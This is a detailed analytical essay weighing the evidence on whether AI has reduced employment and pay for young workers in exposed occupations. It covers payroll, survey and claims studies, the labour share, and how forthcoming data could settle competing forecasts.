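The 13% and 16% figures came from comparisons inside firms. Suppose a bank stops hiring because interest rates have risen. The number of young staff would fall in both its exposed and unexposed jobs, so a comparison within the bank would show no gap. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for such shocks at every firm in every month and still found a large, statistically significant decline.

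That result has since become less secure. For the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen improved how they match ADP's job titles to official occupations and filled in missing occupation codes, which affect about 30% of the sample. The raw gap hardly changed. The within-firm estimates still point to a decline, but their precision now varies from sample to sample. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they acknowledge that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused. The varying precision also weakens their best evidence against the possibility that exposed young people happened to work for firms that were cutting back anyway.

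Other controls compare occupations that are similar in some respect. The table shows, in percentage points, how much faster or slower employment grew from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. It covers firms that ADP has tracked since 2018.

| Characteristic held constant | Ages 22–25 | Ages 35–40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | +0.1 |
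| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −1.1 |
| Share of job adverts that offer remote work | −15.2 | +1.5 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | +1.4 |

Only the education control makes a large difference. It halves the gap among young workers. With all three controls, the remaining gap is 8 points with a standard error of 5.7, so chance could explain it. At firms tracked only since 2021, the education control alone reduces the gap from 19.3 points to 5.9.

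AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, and so affect some occupations because they employ many graduates. Holding education constant would then hide part of AI's effect. Alternatively, something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, and the smaller estimate, which holds education constant, would be nearer the truth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as a range. The data can't easily narrow it because there are hardly any highly educated occupations with very low exposure, and no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates.

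The study's strongest evidence for an AI effect comes from records of conversations with Claude, which it used to separate occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Each standard-deviation increase in delegation was associated with a fall in employment of about 10% for workers aged 22 to 25, 4% for those aged 26 to 30, and close to zero for those over 40. Using AI as an assistant had no such association for young workers and a slightly positive one for workers aged 41 and over. Interest rates and remote work don't obviously predict that combination. But the occupations where people delegate most to AI may already have been in decline before AI arrived, which would make the pattern less decisive.

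### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

The economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet think the pattern reflects "the predictable consequences of a classic macroeconomic shock", according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). They note that the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. When the economy slows, firms stop hiring and fewer people quit, so newcomers suffer most.

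*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk that workers in each occupational group were claiming benefits. The risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in exposed groups, such as computing, than in groups such as construction. That gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and has disappeared in some quarters since 2023. The risk in exposed groups levelled off after the release, when an AI effect should have been growing.

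Frank and colleagues also found that the advantage shrank as interest rates rose. When they ignored interest rates, exposure seemed to raise unemployment risk sharply after ChatGPT's release. When they allowed exposed groups to respond differently to interest rates, the ChatGPT effect was no longer significant and added almost nothing to the model's fit.

This is good evidence against dating AI's effect from November 2022, but it can't rule out the effect in the payroll records. Benefit claims come from people who have lost a job, and many new graduates aren't eligible. If firms stopped hiring 22-year-olds and dismissed nobody, claims would barely change. The claims records also cover only 22 broad occupational groups, so they can't distinguish programmers from software developers or young clerks from old ones.

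Frank and colleagues used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to study newcomers. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier cohorts, and the differences appeared before ChatGPT's release, in some cases a year before. The data end in December 2024, so they don't cover the period when the payroll gap grew from 15% to 19%.

The payroll records also show an early turning point. During the pandemic, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose sharply relative to the least exposed, and by mid-2020 it was about 13 percentage points above its 2018–19 level. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022, and the other 17 took it well below its pre-pandemic level. The decline continued past the point where a correction for overhiring should have stopped, and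 it continued after interest rates came down, when pressure from them should have eased.

I don't think that fully answers the interest-rate explanation. The table's measure of interest-rate sensitivity comes from episodes before 2020, which mainly affected goods-producing industries. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge, it may understate how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

Some of the decline may continue a trend that began long before language models. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, scored all 19,265 O*NET tasks by whether a worker produces something, such as a first draft, or judges whether it is right. White-collar occupations that consist mostly of producing grew more slowly than the others in every period since 2012, and the relationship did not change abruptly after 2022. Gan's distinction resembles Levanon's idea of codifiable work. The Eloundou score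 has a stronger negative relationship with growth in 2022–25 than in 2019–22, but the earlier period includes the pandemic, which makes it a poor baseline.

### Remote work

Remote work also hurts newcomers, because managers find it harder to train people they rarely meet. Unemployment among graduates under 29 averaged 3.1% in 2017–19 and 3.7% in 2022–25. According to CBS News, the New York Fed economist Natalia Emanuel says the growth of remote work explains most of that increase. The Daily Upside puts the share at 64%, or about 0.4 of the 0.6 percentage points.

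Occupations exposed to AI also tend to suit remote work, so Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler included both factors in the same analysis of hiring. The AI effect then shrank sharply, often to nothing, while the remote-work effect remained.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as their payroll data allowed, but got a different result. AI exposure still predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. One reason may be that the two studies define junior workers differently. Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the role, taken from online profiles and job adverts, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age. A 40-year-old who takes an entry-level job is therefore junior only by Lambert and Schindler's definition.

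Remote work can't be the only cause of the payroll gap, because the gap also appears in occupations that people can't do from home. Bank tellers and receptionists, for example, have fairly high AI exposure but have to work in person.

### Do national surveys show the same decline?

Compared with the US economy, ADP's sample has too many large firms and manufacturers and too few shops and restaurants. If young people moved from large firms to small ones, ADP would record a fall in their employment even though they still had jobs.

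Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their payroll results against the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey of households. In the survey, employment of young workers grew 2.2 percentage points more slowly in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. The comparable gap in the payroll data was 13.2 points. The margin of error for the survey estimate runs from 5.5 points slower to 1.1 points faster, so it is consistent with no gap.

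The two sources agree closely about professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21.3 points in the survey and 23.1 in the payroll records. Almost all of the discrepancy comes from education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers in exposed jobs doing far better than others. Some of this may reflect a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey after revising its immigration estimates. Counting respondents without weights widens the overall gap to 4.7 points, still much less than in the payroll records. The 19% figure is therefore a poor estimate for the whole country, although it may be about right for the industries people associate with white-collar work.

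The most recent national evidence comes from Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*. They had three AI models rate each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do, at four stages from the years before chatbots to the AI agents of 2026. They then compared changes in exposure with changes in employment in the Current Population Survey (CPS). Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, occupations with larger increases in exposure had no significant loss of jobs and no higher overall unemployment.

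The result is different for workers under 30. Their number fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of extra exposure, which is roughly the difference between the average office job and the average computing job. Three-year comparisons ending in 2025 showed declines of only 3% to 5%, so the decline is growing. The same method shows no such pattern for 2017–2022.

These two results are consistent. Workers under 30 make up about a quarter of employment in the exposed occupations, so an 8% fall among them would lower the total by about 2%, which a survey of this size can easily miss. Meanwhile, graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same occupations.

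Dominski and colleagues found that the decline in employment was mainly among young workers without a degree, in office support and especially customer service. Technical occupations, where AI's abilities advanced most, contributed little. Payroll data partly support this. Among occupations with few graduates, employment of young workers grew in the least exposed and fell in the most exposed. Among occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, it fell overall, but exposure made much less difference. If AI is reducing entry-level hiring, the clearest evidence so far is for clerks and call handlers, rather than the new graduates in software or consulting who get the most attention.

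The estimated decline barely changes when Dominski and colleagues control for the change in each occupation's share of remote workers, but it shrinks by up to half when they also control for the level of remote work.

### Did graduates face a worse summer in 2026?

If AI began to replace junior professionals in 2026, people looking for their first job that summer should have been among the first affected. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the Current Population Survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 who had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in other months, so the paper compares summer 2026 with the four previous summers.

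Fairlie and Wu found no jump. Unemployment among the new graduates also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. They then counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. This broader rate was nearly two points higher, but it didn't increase significantly either. Across occupations, they found some sign of higher unemployment where remote work was more available.

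Three features of the design make it less damaging to the AI explanation than it first seems:

- The previous four summers include 2023 to 2025, when unemployment among graduates was already elevated. A problem that had built up by 2025 would not appear as a jump in 2026.
- Young people without degrees are a doubtful comparison group if AI has hurt them most, as Dominski and colleagues' results suggest. Two groups that suffer equally show no difference.
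- The samples are small. Suppose the CPS reaches 1,000 such graduates in the labour force each month and 7% are unemployed. The difference between one summer and the average of four others would have a standard error of at least 0.5 points, so a rise of less than a point would probably not be significant.

The study is nevertheless strong evidence against the sudden collapse that several business leaders had warned of. One of them, BlackRock chief executive Larry Fink, feared the highest graduate unemployment in years even without a recession.

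### Longer job searches

An occupation's unemployment rate can rise without any extra layoffs. Suppose 1% of workers lose or leave their jobs each month and 25% of the unemployed find work. Unemployment settles where the two flows balance, at 1 / (1 + 25), or 3.8%. If only 20% of the unemployed find work each month, the rate settles at 4.8%, and the average search lasts five months instead of four.

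*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, especially among young workers. Workers in exposed occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not leaving jobs at a faster rate.

Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso also found, in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026), that job-finding rates fell more for workers in highly exposed occupations. But in their *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), less exposed workers accounted for roughly half of the total national decline since mid-2023. The hiring slowdown has therefore hurt nearly everyone, and workers in exposed occupations somewhat more.

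The November jobs report also shows that many unemployed people take a long time to find work. Only 4.0% of the labour force was unemployed, but 28% of the unemployed had been out of work for at least 27 weeks.

Kaymak's result seems to conflict with that of Dominski and colleagues, who found no higher unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations, but the two studies measured different things. Kaymak ranked occupations by how exposed they are, while Dominski and colleagues ranked them by how much their exposure had risen. Dominski and colleagues also began their comparison in 2023, after some of the deterioration that Frank and colleagues describe. Both methods have trouble with graduates who have never had a job, because the CPS assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job.

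### Firms that adopt AI

If AI is responsible, hiring should fall most where employers use it. The ADP records don't identify firms by name, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could only compare states. The number of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in states where people use Claude most, and it fell least in states where they use it least. That is consistent with AI reducing employment, but states with many early adopters probably also have more technology and finance firms, which had other reasons to cut back.

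Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger used the career records of about 65 million American workers to compare firms that adopted generative AI with other firms, as Gan recounts. They identified adopters by job adverts for people to integrate generative AI into the business. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at adopters had fallen by about 9% relative to other firms, because adopters hired fewer people. Senior employment showed no break in trend. Because firms chose whether to adopt AI, the difference may have other causes. For example, a company that wants to cut costs may both freeze junior hiring and invest in AI, and the AI would then appear to have caused the freeze.

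Denmark offers a better test, because researchers there can link surveys of AI use to government employment records. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found employment declines among young Danes in exposed occupations that resemble the American ones, but the declines were unrelated to whether the employer had adopted AI. If firms that don't use AI cut junior hiring as much as firms that do, AI use inside the firm can't be the main reason. Dominski and colleagues report that other research based on Nordic records finds little effect on young workers.

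Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that makes it less likely that firms stop hiring in anticipation of what AI will soon do, as supporters of the AI explanation could argue. When researchers showed employers evidence of how much white-collar work AI could automate, the employers raised their estimates but did not change their hiring plans. They expected higher productivity, new roles and more training instead.

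### Call centres as a test case

Customer service ranks near the top on observed exposure and accounts for much of the decline that Dominski and colleagues found. Firms can also easily move this work abroad, so when the number of American customer service workers falls, the jobs may have gone to another country, such as the Philippines. A worldwide count avoids this problem because moving a job between countries doesn't change the total.

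The workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that global call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

Relocation alone therefore can't explain the losses in rich countries. The timing also fits an AI explanation better than in the American data on young workers, since the peak came a year after ChatGPT's release and not before it. But a single worldwide series has no comparison group, and self-service websites and apps could have reduced calls over the same period. The decline is also modest for one of the occupations most exposed to AI. In the Philippines, a centre of the industry, the trade association says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (The Straits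 Times, November 2026). A 2023 forecast that the industry would stop growing would have been right, but one that chatbots would eliminate most call centre jobs within three years would have been badly wrong.

### Why do careful studies disagree?

Several of these studies could not have detected the main change the others found, which is that firms hire fewer young people. The table lists what each study counts.

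| Study | What it counts | Compared with | Would it show a drop in hiring of young people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young employees, from payrolls | November 2022 | Yes, at the firms in the sample |
| Dominski and colleagues | Young workers, from the CPS | First half of 2023 | Yes |
| Frank and colleagues | Benefit claims | Each quarter since 2015 | Hardly, since many new graduates can't claim |
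| Fairlie and Wu | Unemployed recent graduates | Summers of 2022–2025 | Only if they find no other work and still want a job |
| Kaymak | Unemployment by occupation | Late 2022 | Partly, since people seeking a first job have no earlier occupation |

The Yale Budget Lab's measure also misses changes in workers' ages within an occupation. The lab tracks how quickly the mix of occupations changes, and that mix stays the same if a firm fills a clerk's post with a 45-year-old instead of a 23-year-old. Dominski and colleagues list the lab's 2025 report among the studies that find little overall effect.

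Age also explains why exposure scores look useful in the payroll data but not in Levanon's analysis. Levanon tested whether the scores predict which white-collar occupations shrink, counting workers of all ages. The payroll gap appears only among young workers, who are too few to shift most occupations' totals. The choice of score matters less here. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternatives to the Eloundou score, and with each one, employment of young workers in the most exposed group had fallen by 10% to 13% since November 2022.

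In nearly every study, exposed occupations as a whole have not suffered large job losses, whether the data come from payrolls or household surveys and whatever the start date. Nearly every study also shows that where young workers have fared worse, firms mostly hired fewer of them rather than dismissing more. The main exception to this second finding is a study of Californian unemployment claims, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

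The decline in employment among young workers is less certain. It appears in payrolls, career records and the Current Population Survey (CPS), but the American Community Survey shows only a small gap, and Gan's own test of young workers in the CPS found no decline. The estimated size depends on the data and on whether the researcher controls for education. No study has yet shown convincingly that AI caused the decline.

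Even the largest estimated decline is well short of Amodei's forecast. The number of young workers in the two most exposed groups fell by 11% in 43 months. At that pace, it would fall by about 15% over the five years Amodei allowed for half of entry-level white-collar jobs to disappear. If the forecast is right, the decline must become several times faster, and payroll records should show the change within a year or two.

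## Have wages and labour's share of income changed?

Employment in exposed occupations as a whole has held up since 2022, but AI could still have hurt workers in ways that headcounts don't measure. Employers could be paying less for the same jobs, or producing more with the same staff and keeping the gain. Either change could show up in the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits.

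AI should affect new hires' pay first. Korinek and colleagues cite research showing that new hires' pay follows productivity almost one for one, while firms reset the base pay of existing staff about once a year and rarely cut it. If AI reduced the demand for bookkeepers, the average bookkeeper's pay might not show it for years. The same paper describes the evidence so far on starting pay in exposed occupations as mixed.

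Average pay can rise when firms stop hiring newcomers, even if nobody gets a raise. Suppose an occupation has 90 experienced workers on $100,000 and 10 newcomers on $50,000, so the average is $95,000. If the number of newcomers halves, the average rises to about $97,400. Payroll records show fewer young workers in occupations exposed to AI since 2022, so rising average pay there is weak evidence that AI is helping the people who do those jobs.

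### How the share can fall while pay stays flat

The labour share is total pay divided by the value of output:

labour share = (*W* × *H*) / (*P* × *Y*)

Here *W* is pay per hour including benefits, *H* is hours worked, *P* is the price of output and *Y* is the quantity produced. The share therefore falls whenever pay per hour grows more slowly than prices and output per hour combined. Take a small economy with 100 workers in which AI raises output by a tenth and prices stay the same:

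| | Before AI | With AI, pay unchanged | With AI, pay up 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pay per worker | $60,000 | $60,000 | $63,000 |
| Value of output | $10 million | $11 million | $11 million |
| Labour share | 60% | 54.5% | 57.3% |

In the middle column, statistics on jobs and wages would not change. In the last column, workers are better off, but the labour share still falls.

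Automation lowers labour's share of income because all the pay for an automated task moves to the machine's owners, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. In the substantial scenario from Anthropic's economists, AI does 12% of all work by 2030, and people lose more tasks than they gain, which lowers labour's share by 6.75%. The remaining human tasks become scarcer relative to the automated ones and attract more spending, which adds back about 2%. Higher demand for computers and other capital raises the return to their owners, which takes off another 1.5%. Together these effects lower labour's share by about 6.2%, from 60% of income to just over 56%.

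In this model, the labour share is a more consistent sign of automation than pay. Korinek and colleagues reran the substantial scenario with different assumptions about how easily the economy can add capital. Average pay ranged from 1.6% below its level without AI to 5.6% above it, but the labour share fell in every run, to between 55.1% and 57.0%.

### Pay in exposed occupations

Pay in the sectors most exposed to AI has kept up with the rest of the economy (Davis, *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, February 2026). After autumn 2022, average weekly wages rose 7.5% nationwide, 8.5% in the most exposed tenth of sectors and 16.7% in computer systems design, before adjusting for inflation. Employment fell by 1% in that tenth of sectors and by 5% in computer systems design, so part of the rise in average pay could come from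 the loss of junior staff.

Across 205 occupations, Davis found no overall relationship between the Felten exposure score and wage growth since late 2022. But the relationship varied with an occupation's experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn newcomers. The median premium is 40%. It is under 10% for fast-food cooks and ticket agents and over 100% for lawyers and insurance underwriters. In an occupation with no premium, one standard deviation of extra exposure was associated with wage growth 0.28 percentage points a year lower. At the median premium the difference was close to zero, and at the 90th-percentile premium wage growth was 0.2 points higher. The association turns positive at a premium of just under 50%.

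Davis's explanation is that AI can supply what people learn from textbooks but not what they learn on the job. AI would then replace workers in jobs where experience adds little, and make experienced workers more valuable in jobs where experience adds a lot.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, found a much larger effect on pay. It followed 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 on an index of how people use Claude. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7% weaker in the highly exposed occupations than in the others, but there was no detectable effect on employment. The wage effect was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% for service workers, and was not significant for the highest earners.

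The 6.7% seems to be a drop in the level of pay, not in its growth rate. The paper puts the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7% of a $72,000 salary. If so, a service worker who would have earned $40,000 was losing almost $10,000 a year within about two years. I don't find that believable, and it makes me doubt the smaller average figure too.

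The study controls for permanent differences between occupations and for changes that affected every occupation in the same year, but not for different trends across occupations. If pay in call centres jumped when employers were short of staff in 2021 and 2022 and then fell back, the study would attribute the fall to AI.

The two studies also measure exposure differently, so they rank jobs differently. Edlich and Slok cite research showing that chat records overstate generic tasks such as editing and programming. But this difference can't explain the whole gap. Both studies find the weakest pay growth in jobs near the bottom, yet even in an occupation with no experience premium, Davis's estimate adds up to only about 0.8% over three years for each standard deviation of exposure.

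A newer academic estimate lies between them. *Practice Makes Perfect* (October 2026) compares how much employers pay for schooling and experience in the top and bottom quarters of occupations on the Felten score. For workers with 16 years of schooling, roughly a bachelor's degree, the total effect is about −3.2, presumably a percentage of pay. The effect on the extra pay for another year of experience changes sign partway through a career, so a single average would hide it. However, the comparison is mostly between desk jobs and manual jobs, so anything else that favoured manual workers after 2022 would also show up as an effect of AI.

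| | Exposure measure | Occupations compared | Estimated effect on pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis | Felten score | 205, across the whole range | None on average, slightly negative where experience adds little |
| Edlich and Slok | Use of Claude | 321, split at a score of 0.5 | 6.7% lower |
| *Practice Makes Perfect* | Felten score | Top quarter and bottom quarter | About 3% lower for workers with 16 years of schooling |

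In the payroll records that show fewer young workers in exposed jobs, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the opposite of Apollo's result, with employers so far adjusting employment more than base pay. Base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, which make up a large part of pay at many technology companies, so the records would miss a cut in either.

I give Apollo's estimate the least weight because its result for service workers is so extreme and its method can't separate AI from other changes in low-wage pay. The other evidence suggests an effect of a few per cent at most, which probably differs between newcomers and experienced workers.

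### A record low after a long decline

American workers received 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Most of the decline happened long before ChatGPT. Conversable Economist's *The Declining US Labor Share Explicated* (2017) puts the labour share's usual range at 63–65% from the 1950s to the early 1970s, 61–63% in the 1980s and 1990s, and 56–58% after 2009. The share also fell in many other rich countries (Giandrea and Sprague, *Estimating the U.S. labor share*, 2017).

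Part of the long decline in labour's share comes from how statisticians treat the self-employed. A shopkeeper's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the money invested in the shop, and nobody records the split. BLS assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees in the same sector. The economist Roc Armenter, whose work BLS has summarised, estimated that this method accounts for a third to a half of the fall after 2000.

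The Tax Foundation's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* estimates that capital would receive only 31.7% of net income even if all the income of the self-employed counted as capital income, which leaves more than two thirds for labour. The BLS figure is lower partly because it covers only businesses outside farming. Mullin (2019) explains in *Three Measures of Labor's Share* that it leaves out government and households. A forecast about the labour share therefore has to name which series it uses.

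The BLS series also changes after publication. I calculated the final column of the next table from the November release, dividing the index of labour costs per unit of output by the index of output prices. This gives the labour share, apart from a constant factor.

| Quarter | Figures BLS published earlier | Implied by the November 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 53.8% | 54.1% |
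| First quarter of 2026 | 54.1%, then 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.9%, then 52.8% | 53.4% |

In August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimated labour's share at 52.9% for the second quarter, then lowered the estimate to 52.8% in September. The annual revision of the national accounts then raised it by about 0.6 points, roughly two thirds of the share's fall over the past year. BLS had reported a record low for the fourth quarter of 2025, but the revised data show a higher share than in the quarter before. BLS will revise the third-quarter figure on 8 December.

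Labour's share of income has fallen by about 0.9 points since the third quarter of 2025, when it was 53.9%. In that time hourly pay rose 4.5%, output per hour 2.1% and output prices 4.1%, so prices and productivity together outgrew pay by about 1.7%. Productivity grew at about its long-run average of 2.2% a year, so AI doesn't appear to have suddenly made workers far more productive. Faster price growth is the more likely reason the share fell. If prices had risen by 2.7%, as they did the year before, and nothing else had changed, the share would have fallen by only about 0.2 points.

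### Would a fall caused by AI stand out by 2028?

In Anthropic's three scenarios, the labour share in January 2030 is 59.4% (modest), 56.1% (substantial) or 45.2% (extreme). The model starts from 60%, a conventional value for the whole economy, while the record low of 53% comes from the narrower BLS series, so only changes in the two measures are comparable, not their levels. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* mentions the fall from 60% to 45% alongside the record low, which might wrongly suggest that half of the fall has already happened.

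If labour's share fell in a straight line from 60%, it would drop by 0.2, 1.1 or 4.2 points a year over the three and a half years from mid-2026, depending on the scenario. This overstates the change visible by 2028, because Korinek and colleagues expect almost all of the difference between the scenarios to appear after 2027. The table uses the model's equations to estimate the share in mid-2026 and mid-2028. For the final column, I applied the same proportional fall to the BLS series and assumed that it would also keep falling by 0.3 points a year for other reasons, as it did on average between 2017 and 2025.

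| Scenario | Mid-2026 | Mid-2028 | January 2030 | Fall a year, to mid-2028 | Fall a year, after mid-2028 | BLS series in mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI effect | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 | 0 | 52.8% |
| Modest | 59.8% | 59.6% | 59.4% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.6% |
| Substantial | 59.5% | 58.2% | 56.1% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 51.7% |
| Extreme | 59.2% | 54.0% | 45.2% | 2.6 | 5.9 | 48.1% |

By mid-2028 the modest scenario would have no visible effect on labour's share. It is the closest of the three to a standard economist's estimate, with a GDP gain only slightly larger than Daron Acemoglu expects. The substantial scenario would leave the BLS series about one point lower than the modest one, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary movement. The share fell by almost as much in the past year, when prices surged, and a single revision moved one quarter's figure by 0.6 points. Only the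 extreme scenario would be obvious, because it would lower the share more in two years than it has fallen since the early 2010s.

Metaculus has a question on the labour share of national income in 2030 and 2035, according to the announcement of its *Labor Automation Tournament*. A comment on the Metaculus Hub calls a fall of "even a few percentage points" a major shift by historical standards. If that means three points between 2025 and 2035, the share would fall by 0.3 points a year, as it has since 2017, so the fall would not be evidence that AI had changed anything. A forecaster who expects AI to redirect income to capital should predict a faster fall.

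A forecast that could separate the extreme scenario from the others might read: "There is a *p*% chance that the BLS labour share for the second quarter of 2028, as published in November 2028, will be below 50%." The forecast specifies the release date because the BLS revises its figures.

Detecting the substantial scenario also requires productivity data. When prices rise faster than pay, the labour share falls but output per hour doesn't grow any faster. In the substantial scenario, the economy is growing by 5.4% a year by the start of 2030, faster than at the peak of the dot-com boom, while the labour force grows by only a third of a per cent. If the labour share fell by a percentage point a year while productivity growth stayed near 2%, the cause would probably be something other than the scenario's AI boom.

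## Which disagreements will the coming data settle?

The labour share is a poor test of AI's effect before 2030, because a surge in prices can lower it as much as AI can. Other disputes should be easier to settle, as long as the two sides' predictions differ by more than the usual errors in forecasts and statistics.

| Dispute | Data and release date | One side expects | The other side expects | Is the gap larger than ordinary error? |
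|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS and Metaculus on total employment | BLS job totals for 2030, due in 2031 | BLS: +1.7% since 2025 | Metaculus: −0.9% | No |
| BLS and Metaculus on software developers | OEWS for May 2030, due in spring 2031 | BLS: about +5%, if growth is steady | Metaculus: −6.7% | Barely |
| Amodei and the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey on unemployment | CPS for March to May 2030, due by June 2030 | Amodei: 10% to 20% | Economists: 5%, or 6% if AI progress is rapid | Yes, unless there is a severe recession |
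| Exposure scores and Levanon on which office jobs shrink | OEWS for May 2026 to May 2029, due from 2027 to 2030 | Scores, read as forecasts: managers and lawyers shrink at least as much as clerks | Levanon: claims adjusters, compensation specialists and cost estimators start to shrink | Not for one occupation, possibly for the whole pattern |
| AI and other causes of the shortfall of young workers in exposed jobs | ADP payroll records, through mid-2028 | AI: the shortfall grows from 19% to about 28% | Other causes: it levels off or narrows | Yes for the size, less clearly for the cause |
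| Korinek and colleagues' modest and substantial scenarios | CPS for January 2030, due in February 2030 | Modest: unemployment up 0.1 points | Substantial: up 0.8 points | No |
| Their modest and extreme scenarios | The same | Modest: up 0.1 points | Extreme: up 8.1 points | Yes |

### How large is an ordinary error?

BLS's ten-year projections for occupations that writers had called vulnerable to automation were off by 15 percentage points on average. If such errors build up like random steps, they grow with the square root of time, so a typical miss would be about 8 points after three years and 11 after five. The BLS and Metaculus forecasts for software developers in 2030 are about 12 points apart. One will turn out closer to the actual figure, but an ordinary forecasting error could produce a gap of that size.

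The forecasts of total employment differ by only 2.6 points in 2030 and 5.7 points in 2035. BLS missed total employment by 3.5 points for 2008–18 and by 6.4 points for 2014–24, mainly because of where each decade fell in the business cycle. A recession or a change in immigration policy could easily decide which forecast looks better.

Unemployment is the clearest test of Amodei's forecast, since his lowest figure is twice the median economist's forecast. A rate near 5% in spring 2030 would count heavily against anyone who had given his forecast a high probability. A rate of 7.5% would fit neither forecast well, and an ordinary recession could produce it. Even 10% would not prove that AI was the cause, because the annual rate came close to 10% after the 2008 financial crisis, as Korinek and colleagues note.

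Levanon's three occupations are harder to judge. Three-year forecasts are typically off by 8 points, so an occupation with no underlying trend has roughly a 30% chance of shrinking by 5% or more. If the three were independent, all of them would shrink that much by chance about 3% of the time, so seeing it happen would be fairly good evidence for his rule. They aren't fully independent, since a slump in construction or insurance could hit several at once. The evidence would be stronger if employment of lawyers and managers kept growing at the same time.

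If the shortfall of young workers in AI-exposed occupations keeps growing at its recent pace, it will reach about 28% by June 2028. Any adjustment by employers to pandemic overhiring or higher interest rates should be over by then, and remote work should increase the shortfall further only if it keeps spreading. If the shortfall stops growing while AI keeps improving and firms use it more, the case that AI is causing the shortfall will look much weaker.

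The main difficulty in telling the modest and substantial scenarios apart is that nobody knows how the share of the labour force in cognitive occupations would have changed without AI. Sampling error is a smaller problem, because the CPS should measure that share to within a fraction of a percentage point and the scenarios differ by two points.

### How much should one result change a forecast?

The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed gave slow AI progress by 2030 a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. After a result comes in, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities. Each scenario's old probability is multiplied by its likelihood, which is the chance of seeing that result if the scenario is true, and each product is then divided by the sum of all three.

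Customer service is a good test case because the rapid scenario includes AI that outperforms all customer service agents. Employment of customer service representatives fell by 4.8% in the year to May 2025. At that pace, it would be 14% lower in May 2028 than in May 2025. The likelihoods below are invented for illustration. Each column omits the probability of a fall between 20% and 25%.

| Fall in OEWS employment, May 2025 to May 2028 | Likelihood if progress is slow | If moderate | If rapid | Chance of rapid progress after the result |
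|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% or more | 2% | 8% | 30% | 48% |
| 15% to 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 14% |
| Less than 15%, or growth | 75% | 65% | 35% | 8% |

For a fall of 25% or more, the products are 0.386 × 0.02 = 0.0077 for slow progress, 0.474 × 0.08 = 0.0379 for moderate progress and 0.14 × 0.30 = 0.0420 for rapid progress. They add up to 0.0876, so a fall that large would raise the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 0.0420 / 0.0876 = 48%.

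In this example, a fall of 15% to 20%, or around 400,000 to 500,000 jobs, is equally likely under all three scenarios. Seeing one would therefore leave the chance of rapid progress at 14%, even though newspapers would report it as evidence about AI.

The update is only as reliable as the likelihoods used to calculate it. Someone who gave the large fall a 15% chance under rapid progress, instead of 30%, would end up with a 32% probability of rapid progress instead of 48%. Two people can see the same OEWS release and disagree afterwards, so forecasters should publish their likelihoods before the release.

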